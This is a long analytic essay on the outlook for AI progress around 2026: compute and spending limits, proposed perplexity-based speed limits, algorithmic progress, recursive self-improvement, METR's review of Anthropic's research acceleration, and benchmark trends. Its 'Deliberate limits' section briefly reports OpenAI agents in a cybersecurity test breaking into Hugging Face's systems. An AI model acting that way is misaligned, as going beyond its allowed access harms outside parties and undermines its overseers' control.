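Some evidence suggests that a shortage of text was not yet holding back pretraining in 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the prediction error of OpenAI's models fell much faster that year than before, which the company attributes mainly to long-term research and investment in compute. But OpenAI measured the error on computer code. Programs can check code automatically, so good synthetic data is easier to make for code than for history or law, where a shortage might show up first.

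### Money

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720–740 billion for the full year. Microsoft recently cut its plan by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late delivering data-centre capacity.

These companies used to pay for these investments out of their profits. A year ago, Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left in the third quarter after running costs and investment. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ* reports that this year they were $45.2 billion short. Google's parent, Alphabet, plans to sell investors $85 billion of securities, and Meta plans to sell $95 billion. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America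 estimate that the largest data-centre companies could invest $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their businesses would bring in.

Investors are getting nervous about this spending. The four companies lost about $900 billion in market value after publishing their third-quarter results, although Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) notes that slower growth in Google's search business also played a part. The companies are still highly profitable and can borrow, but lenders and shareholders will now have more say in how fast spending grows, and they can change their minds within weeks.

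Compute grows both because each dollar buys more of it and because companies spend more. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* reports an Epoch AI estimate that the computing power a dollar buys has risen about 49% a year since 2023. If the supply of new chips grows 2.5-fold a year, better value accounts for a factor of 1.49 and higher spending for the remaining factor of about 1.7. For its training compute to grow fivefold a year, a developer must increase its spending about 3.4-fold a year, unless it runs its chips for longer or devotes more of them to training. Epoch AI finds that leading developers are increasing their spending on compute at close to that rate, threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic.

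Neither company can keep growing its spending this fast for long. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. Two more years of fourfold annual growth would bring this to about $640 billion a year, not far below the combined 2026 investment plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Money could become the main limit around 2028, earlier if investors lose patience, or later if AI companies' revenue grows fast enough to cover the bills.

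### What happens when spending stops rising

Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year until the end of 2028, when developers can no longer raise their spending. Suppose also that each dollar continues to buy 49% more computing power every year, and that the largest run always takes the same share of the budget and lasts equally long. These are assumptions chosen for illustration. Compute would then grow 1.49-fold a year instead of fivefold. If it grows by a factor g each year, a further hundredfold increase takes

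years = ln(100) / ln(g).

The same formula gives the time for other limits. If developers could buy more chips but no more electricity, compute could grow only as fast as chips' energy efficiency, which Heffernan estimates is growing 34% a year.

| Situation | Growth in training compute per year | Years for a further hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Recent trend continues | 5-fold | 2.9 |
| Growth falls to that of chip supply | 2.5-fold | 5.0 |
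| Spending stays flat | 1.49-fold | 11.5 |
| Electricity use stays flat | 1.34-fold | 15.7 |

If spending stayed flat, the next hundredfold increase in compute would arrive in mid-2040 instead of late 2031. This would be a severe slowdown in one input but not a plateau, because compute would still double every 21 months.

The change would probably be less abrupt than in the example, because chips last for several years and a developer's stock would keep growing for a while after its annual purchases levelled off. But the 49% annual gain might not last. If memory became much more expensive and the gain fell to 30% a year, a hundredfold increase would take almost 18 years.

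### Deliberate limits

Developers could also choose to slow down while they still had chips, power and money to spare, as OpenAI and Anthropic briefly did in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Associated Press reported that in September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and said publicly that it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

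Pauses of a few weeks hardly affect a trend measured over years. Suppliers keep delivering chips during a pause, so a developer can make up some of the lost time by training on more hardware afterwards. To slow progress substantially, a pause would have to last much longer or also stop data centre construction.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of uncontrolled progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX appeared to support him, according to Clubic's *OpenAI : voici comment l'entreprise veut freiner le développement de l’IA*. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, told investors in its prospectus that Amodei's call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

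*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) proposes defining such a limit in terms of perplexity, whose logarithm is the loss in the scaling laws. OpenAI measures perplexity on a portion of its own code that it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began solving long-standing mathematical problems about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

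Developers would agree on a value that no model may go below until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. They could move to the next limit once they reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki expects new and unknown capabilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68. He fears that as soon as 2027, AI could help produce a rush of advances in pretraining, faster than monitoring can improve.

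A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on compute because perplexity scores reflect gains from more efficient methods. If researchers found a method that needed only a tenth of the compute, they could stay within a compute limit and still build a much stronger model than the limit's designers intended. Perplexity scores also allow comparisons between companies, at least in some cases. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's code and got 0.819, in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

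That comparison worked because both companies split text into tokens the same way. Suppose two equally good models have a total loss of 760 on the same file. If one divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their losses per token will be 0.76 and 0.95. Developers could avoid this by dividing the total loss by the file's length in bytes, but they would still need a test text that none of them had used in training, and somebody to check the results.

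Perplexity also has a bigger weakness, which is that it misses improvements made after pretraining. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have barely slowed OpenAI's progress up to GPT-5.2, because that progress came mostly from later training and longer reasoning. Companies that reached a limit today could put their compute into reinforcement learning instead, so a perplexity limit would need to be combined with other limits, as Pachocki himself accepts.

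International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the chief scientist also left open what exactly the milestone would be, how to measure it and who would verify it. Altman backs the plan, but it would need the agreement of Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, it would also need the agreement of the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further.

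Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat. On this view, each company can stop when it finds a problem. But a company that delays a model on its own risks losing customers to competitors that don't, which is why Amodei and Pachocki want common rules.

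President Trump has also ruled out "putting on brakes", CBS News reported. A common argument against a pause in the United States is that it would let China catch up. How long the United States could pause before that happened depends partly on the size of its lead. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest. If the record for a single site has grown at the recent rate, it passed that level about 27 months ago. This suggests that American developers could pause for some months without losing their lead in computing power. However, this comparison covers only two sites, and Chinese developers could still catch up through better algorithms.

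## Can better algorithms, increasingly found by AI, make up for slower growth in inputs?

If developers stopped raising their spending on hardware, training compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year instead of fivefold. Better algorithms could make up for some or all of the difference. Researchers track the combined effect as effective compute, the amount of compute that a developer using older methods would have needed for the same result. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 15-fold. If training compute grew only 1.5-fold, algorithms would have to become ten times as efficient every year to match that rate.

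Speeding up research that much would once have taken vastly more researchers. But AI systems now do part of the work, and better algorithms make those systems more capable or cheaper to run. This feedback is called recursive self-improvement. Even AI that only assists human researchers contributes to it by speeding up the development of later systems.

### How fast algorithms improve

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected more than 200 test results of language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each token of training data becomes more valuable over time. In simplified form,

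L = E + A/(N × e^(g_N × t))^α + B/(D × e^(g_D × t))^β.

The new symbols are t, the time in years, and g_N and g_D, the rates at which better methods increase the value of a parameter and a token. A later developer can reach the same loss with a smaller N and D. Since compute is proportional to N × D, the compute needed falls at the combined rate g_N + g_D. They found that this requirement halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, which is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency per year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

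*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used benchmark scores instead of prediction error and found rates that were higher but broadly consistent with this. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, gave a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025). He compared how much training compute successive models needed to reach the same benchmark performance.

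The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Scher measured how quickly other developers can match an existing capability with less compute. Those developers know the capability is possible, and they can distil a large model into a small one without counting the large model's training compute. A developer at the frontier has nobody to copy, so the lower estimates are a better guide to whether algorithms can replace hardware there. However, the threefold figure rests on data that end in 2023, before reasoning models, and prediction error does not capture most of what later training adds.

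### Gains that appear only at scale

Some of the measured progress also depends on hardware. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the individual inventions behind an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed important inventions from small models and measured how much worse the models became. These inventions accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Using other research, they estimated that the remaining inventions multiplied this by less than ten, so the total was under 100-fold.

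They then trained models of different sizes and found that the biggest advance, the transformer, became more valuable with scale. The transformer is the network design behind today's language models and replaced an older design called the LSTM. By extrapolating its growing advantage, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to the transformer.

Suppose that the reducible error of an old method falls as C^(−a) and that of a new method as C^(−b), where b is larger than a, and that the two are equally good at C = 1. To match the new method, the old one needs compute of C^(b/a), so the new method's efficiency gain is

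gain = C^(b/a − 1).

If b is 20% larger than a, the gain is 2.5-fold at a compute of 100 and 6.3-fold at 10,000. The method is the same at both levels, but a standard estimate would count this increase in the gain as algorithmic progress.

Gains of this kind would stop growing if compute did. The other algorithmic gains, under 100-fold in 11 years, amount to at most about 1.5-fold a year. If only those continued while hardware also grew 1.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow about 2.3-fold a year, and a hundredfold increase would take five and a half years instead of less than two. This case is pessimistic because a developer whose compute had stalled could still use its huge data centres to look for methods that work well at that size. The result also depends heavily on one invention, and the next important one may work equally well at every scale.

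### Why ideas get harder to find

Economists describe the link between research and progress with a research production function. A common form is

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β).

A is the level of technology (here, the efficiency of AI algorithms), R is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology advances. If β is zero, a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth.

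The best-known evidence that β is above zero is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues found that after about 43 years, keeping up this pace took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. The doublings over that period amount to a three-million-fold improvement. With λ set to 1, β is ln(18)/ln(3,000,000), or about 0.2, so each doubling required about 15% more research effort than the one before.

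The chip industry kept progress steady by hiring more researchers. In the formula, if research effort grows at a constant rate n, technology eventually grows at the rate λn/β. If effort stops growing, progress slows a little more with every improvement. AI companies can't increase their human staff rapidly forever, so in the long run progress depends on how much research AI can do.

### When automated research accelerates, holds steady or fades

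Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. R is then proportional to A, and the formula becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β).

Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, holds steady if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller. Each doubling of efficiency after the first takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. In the examples below, λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes eight months, as in the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues.

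| | β | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerates | 0.4 | 2.3 months | 3.9 years |
| Holds steady | 0.6 | 8 months | 6.7 years |
| Fades | 0.8 | 28 months | 13.5 years |

In the accelerating case, the formula predicts infinite efficiency after a little over five years. That is impossible, so some other limit would have to take effect first. Even in the fading case, algorithms improve 1,000-fold, and progress slows but doesn't stop.

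The chip example also shows that research can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find. With λ at 1 and β at 0.2, fully automated research of this kind would do so. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates that the ratio of λ to β for AI software is between 0.4 and 3.6. Within that range, fully automated research could slow down, hold steady or accelerate.

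The simple model leaves out two opposing effects. Better algorithms can make each AI researcher more capable as well as cheaper to run, which strengthens the feedback. But AI does only part of the research today, so a 1% gain in A raises research effort by less than 1%. If a 1% gain raises effort by φ per cent, progress accelerates only when φ × λ is greater than β. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), which METR's *Notes* introduce, models whether such feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

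### Experiments need chips

AI researchers have to train models with a method to find out whether it works, and that takes chips. Suppose that half the time in a research project goes on thinking and programming and the other half on waiting for experiments. If AI makes the first half ten times faster, the project takes 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of the original time, so research speeds up only 1.8-fold. Even if thinking and programming took no time at all, research would only be twice as fast.

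Researchers can get around some of this by choosing experiments more carefully, stopping unpromising ones early or testing ideas on smaller models. More efficient algorithms also let them run more experiments on the same chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to try to measure how far better thinking can replace computation. In their basic model, researchers and compute could replace each other fairly easily. But when they took into account that experiments must grow along with the largest models, a shortage of either one held back progress.

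Gundlach and colleagues' results are a reason to take the second version seriously. A small experiment could easily miss an invention like the transformer if most of its advantage appears only at large scale. But four companies over ten years provide too little data to settle the matter.

### Anthropic's measures of its own automation

Anthropic has published more figures than most developers on how much its AI contributes to research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate.

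By mid-2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its software, and a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as before. Tom's Hardware also reports an internal test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. But this is a task whose results can be checked, and it is only one part of research.

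Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the eightfold increase in code "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Even so, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from it that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. His calculation relies on standard economic assumptions and on each line of code being as good as before. Others at METR disagree. The assumption about quality matters a lot, because AI may write longer programs for the same job, or programs that nobody would have found worth writing by hand.

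Staff surveys give even less certain answers. The Decoder reported that 130 Anthropic employees surveyed in March 2026 gave a median estimate that Mythos Preview increased their output fourfold, and that the company thought the real figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, such a gain would make AI assistance as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood Research considers this very unlikely.

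People also tend to confuse working faster with producing more value. In a survey by METR (2026), participants reported a median threefold gain in speed from AI tools but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. One reason for such a gap is that people use AI for tasks they would previously have skipped. If a chart that would once have taken a day now takes ten minutes, the time saving looks enormous, but the chart may not have been worth a day's work.

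### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tested these claims against Anthropic's internal data in an assessment published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR received scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. Anthropic refused a few requests for data, according to the Indian Express.

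METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, the company makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the confidence interval understates the uncertainty.

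When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, so that part of the apparent acceleration is only a correction. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's models look comparatively worse than they are.

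The result also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could still see a single jump when Mythos appeared and an otherwise unchanged trend. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had suggested that Anthropic might have produced that jump without faster research, either by using unusually large amounts of compute or by tuning its models to its internal benchmarks. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Tuning is harder to rule out because the main measurement relies on Anthropic's version of the index.

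METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. This share is much less certain than the acceleration itself. In informal polls, employees reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster. In the example where half of research time is spent waiting for experiments, a 12-fold gain in the other half would speed up research 1.8-fold. Large gains for individuals are therefore consistent with a doubling for the company.

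METR found no sign that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Outsiders can't check the analysis because Anthropic removed it from the public version of the report. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster.

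The redactions make METR's conclusions much weaker as public evidence, although its staff have no obvious reason to exaggerate. Mowshowitz notes that the staff did not expect a substantial acceleration before they saw the data.

A rough calculation shows why the difference between 1.9 and 1.4 matters. Suppose that capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, that hardware grows fivefold a year throughout, and that algorithms used to become three times as efficient each year. If capability then rose 1.9 times as fast with no extra growth in hardware, algorithms would have to be improving about 34-fold a year, far more than the tenfold needed to make up for flat spending. With the pooled figure of 1.4, they would be improving about ninefold, just short of what is needed. In both cases, however, researchers made the gains while their supply of chips was growing quickly, and the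 calculation can't show whether they could keep up the pace once that growth slowed.

### What Anthropic had told the public

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speedup.

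METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and questions that were too coarse.

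Anthropic's estimate of the acceleration rose during the autumn, from 1.5 or more in its September technical documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 in the later documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Much of the apparent disagreement over whether progress had doubled therefore comes from the choice of models and dates. The estimates of 1.7 and 1.9 are also well within each other's margin of error, and both are below the threshold of two that a company has set.

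Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He defended the redactions, saying they avoided giving others "a roadmap" for going faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his promise that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood against its safety policy.

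### Is the feedback strong enough?

An acceleration caused by AI can still fade. Suppose better tools double the speed of research once and then stop improving, while the number of researchers stays the same. With a β of 0.8, progress would return to its original pace once algorithms had become 2.4 times as efficient, because new ideas would then be twice as hard to find. The acceleration lasts only if each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than it increases the difficulty of finding the next improvement.

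Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback from AI improving AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam, a futurist who predicted the fall in the price of solar power, accepts that this feedback already exists and expects AI to progress very rapidly compared with other technologies. But he argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that impressive AI figures translate into much smaller practical gains, and that developers need exponentially more resources to keep up the current pace. In his view, developers may need better AI to stop progress from slowing.

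The research production function shows what feedback of that strength would do. Call its strength s, defined as φ × λ/β, so that progress sustains itself when s reaches 1. If outside inputs such as staff and chips grow steadily, feedback multiplies the long-run rate of progress by

1 / (1 − s).

Naam's estimate corresponds to an s of 0.1 to 0.2, which would make progress 11% to 25% faster. Feedback of this strength would add to the gains from growing inputs, but it could not replace them. If hardware growth fell from fivefold to 1.5-fold a year, its logarithmic rate would fall by about three quarters. If all the outside inputs slowed that much, the feedback would recover only a small part of the loss.

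One of Naam's arguments, written in September before METR's assessment, was that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's results weaken that argument, at least for one company, because they include models he could not have seen. He also used OpenAI's data as evidence of weak feedback, but the success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October. Neither result directly refutes his estimate of s, since measuring the current speed of progress doesn't show how quickly ideas are getting harder to find.

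The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, remains undecided because Naam's case rests on many assumptions. He also doubts that the dispute matters much in practice. AI is improving so fast that he expects it to be far beyond human ability in most areas by 2040, even without runaway feedback. His forecast assumes that the present pace will last, which would require continued growth in chips and money if Naam is right about the feedback.

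## Do the measured trends show any slowing?

Smith's forecast assumes that AI will keep improving at its present pace. The main measures of progress kept rising both times since 2024 that critics and some insiders announced a slowdown.

### Earlier claims of a wall

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 the following February.

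These reports were probably right about pretraining, as OpenAI's perplexity figures later suggested. But OpenAI had already released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and reasoning models kept progress going. Epoch AI now dates the start of a faster trend in the ECI to early 2024. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), calls the timing ironic because people were saying then that pretraining had hit a wall.

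The second claim came in August 2025, when many users found GPT-5 disappointing and some commentators concluded that AI had stalled. On METR's enlarged task suite, GPT-5's 50% time horizon was 214 minutes, compared with 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 121 minutes for o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. GPT-5's time horizon was therefore less than twice o3's but about 60 times GPT-4's, and users had already received most of the gain over GPT-4 from the models released in between.

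The ECI and two hard benchmarks cover the period that followed. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, and ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The benchmark scores come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) and the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

| Measure | Date | Best result |
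|---|---|---|
| ECI | March 2023 | 125.8 (GPT-4) |
| | December 2024 | 142.3 (o1) |
| | August 2025 | 150 (GPT-5) |
| | September 2026 | 167 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% |
| | September 2026 | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| | July 2026 | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
| | September 2026 | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The ECI record rose by about 9 points a year between GPT-4 and o1, and by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark gains are harder to interpret. Epoch AI replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026, so the two scores come from slightly different tests. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when it could use memory-management features that OpenAI had designed, so the software around a model can greatly affect its score. But neither complication could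 produce gains this large if progress had stalled.

SWE-bench Verified has the opposite problem, because its scores can stop rising for reasons that have little to do with the models. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's programming problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Drawing a line through a few record-setting models leaves a lot of room for judgment. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied a stricter method to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, which tests how well models write machine-learning code.

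The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line. The second had two straight segments, with a break at the best-fitting date, and the third had separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models. The other five bent upwards to different degrees. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

A flexible curve can follow past data closely and still predict badly, so the researchers scored the curves on data not used to fit them. For the ECI, they first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and used it to predict the later ones. They then added one more observation, refitted the curves and repeated this until the data ran out. Their main score was the typical prediction error over the next six months. They also prepared the data in four ways, partly so that companies releasing models more often would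 not look like faster progress.

Progress had sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the three measures. In that fit, performance jumped once when reasoning models arrived, and reasoning models then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the current growth rate precisely.

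WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not concentrated on in reinforcement learning. Also, only about a year of the data predates reasoning models, which is too little to detect a moderate change of pace. Epoch AI warns that the other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, and that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

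The study is stronger evidence of past acceleration than of continued growth. None of the eight curves has a ceiling, so the method could not have predicted a plateau even if one were close. But the curve with a single break could have shown a recent slowdown, and it was not the best on any measure.

### A model with a plateau in it

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) includes curves with a ceiling. It first fits a single S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point, where growth in minutes begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had reported that the inflection point of such a curve would come only in the distant future.

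They then proposed a model that treats reasoning as a separate technology:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

"Base" stands for what a model can do without reasoning training, and "reasoning" for what that training adds, which is zero for models without it. Each follows its own S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The fitted curve for base capability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024, just after the first reasoning model, and the curve for reasoning reaches its own on 6 June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

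The model multiplies the two parts because reasoning is of little use without a good base model. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of S-curves that flatten one after another can grow almost exponentially for a long time, then levels off once the last one has flattened. Further growth would then require another breakthrough as large as reasoning. They present this as a plausible alternative to the exponential and do not claim to show that a plateau is coming.

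In the simplified version used for the proof, growth on a logarithmic scale can only slow, because it falls each time a component levels off, so that version can't produce the acceleration that Epoch AI found. The fitted version can, because reasoning starts contributing partway through. Ge and colleagues and Epoch AI therefore largely agree about what happened in 2024, but they disagree about whether the gains from reasoning will keep following a straight line or bend.

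Later measurements don't fit the single S-curve. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so an inflection around June 2025, when METR's best estimates were about 100 minutes on the task suite that Ge and colleagues used, implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as their paper, was 12 hours. Part of the difference comes from METR's new task suite, which raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%, but raising the ceiling by the same percentage would bring it to only about five hours.

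The curve probably failed because of how Ge and colleagues fitted it. They minimised the squared error in minutes, so a 10% error on a three-hour horizon counted about 2,000 times as much as a 10% error on a four-minute one. As a result, a handful of models from 2025 determined the curve's shape. Their list also didn't include Claude Opus 4.5, although METR had already estimated its horizon at 289 minutes (range 110 to 1,268) on the old suite.

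The two-part model is harder to dismiss because its growth forecast matched METR's until July 2026. The limited evidence since then counts against it. The ECI record was still rising at its earlier pace in September, and METR's November update, four and a half months after the forecasts diverged, still found exponential growth on some kinds of tasks. But if the reasoning curve began to flatten a year later than estimated, the same model would fit these results and still predict a plateau.

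### METR's series up to November 2026

The values below come from METR's January 2026 release, except those for the last two models, which METR added later.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
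| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond reliable range |

In January, METR put the doubling time for AI time horizons at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year* gives a slower recent rate of tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Before 2024 the rate was about threefold a year. The essay predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of compute spending, for much the same reason Ord gives.

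No such return was visible in early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes its author's January prediction that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. A month later, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached half that. But Todd points out that this model was above the trend only at a 50% success rate, and that at 80% it was on the trend or slightly below it.

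METR's public chart stopped with Mythos Preview in May, but this doesn't mean that progress stopped. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the chart's task suite, and it lacks the staff to test every release.

Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks in the 20 November update to raise that 16-hour limit. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, while models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment. The update covers only public models, which lag behind the models companies have in-house. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the unreleased Anthropic models METR examined for its separate assessment finished training between July and October.

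A new task suite can also change the measured trend. When METR enlarged the old suite in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, even though the models hadn't changed. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for newer models. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. The November tasks could also shift the trend, in either direction.

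### Objections to the measure

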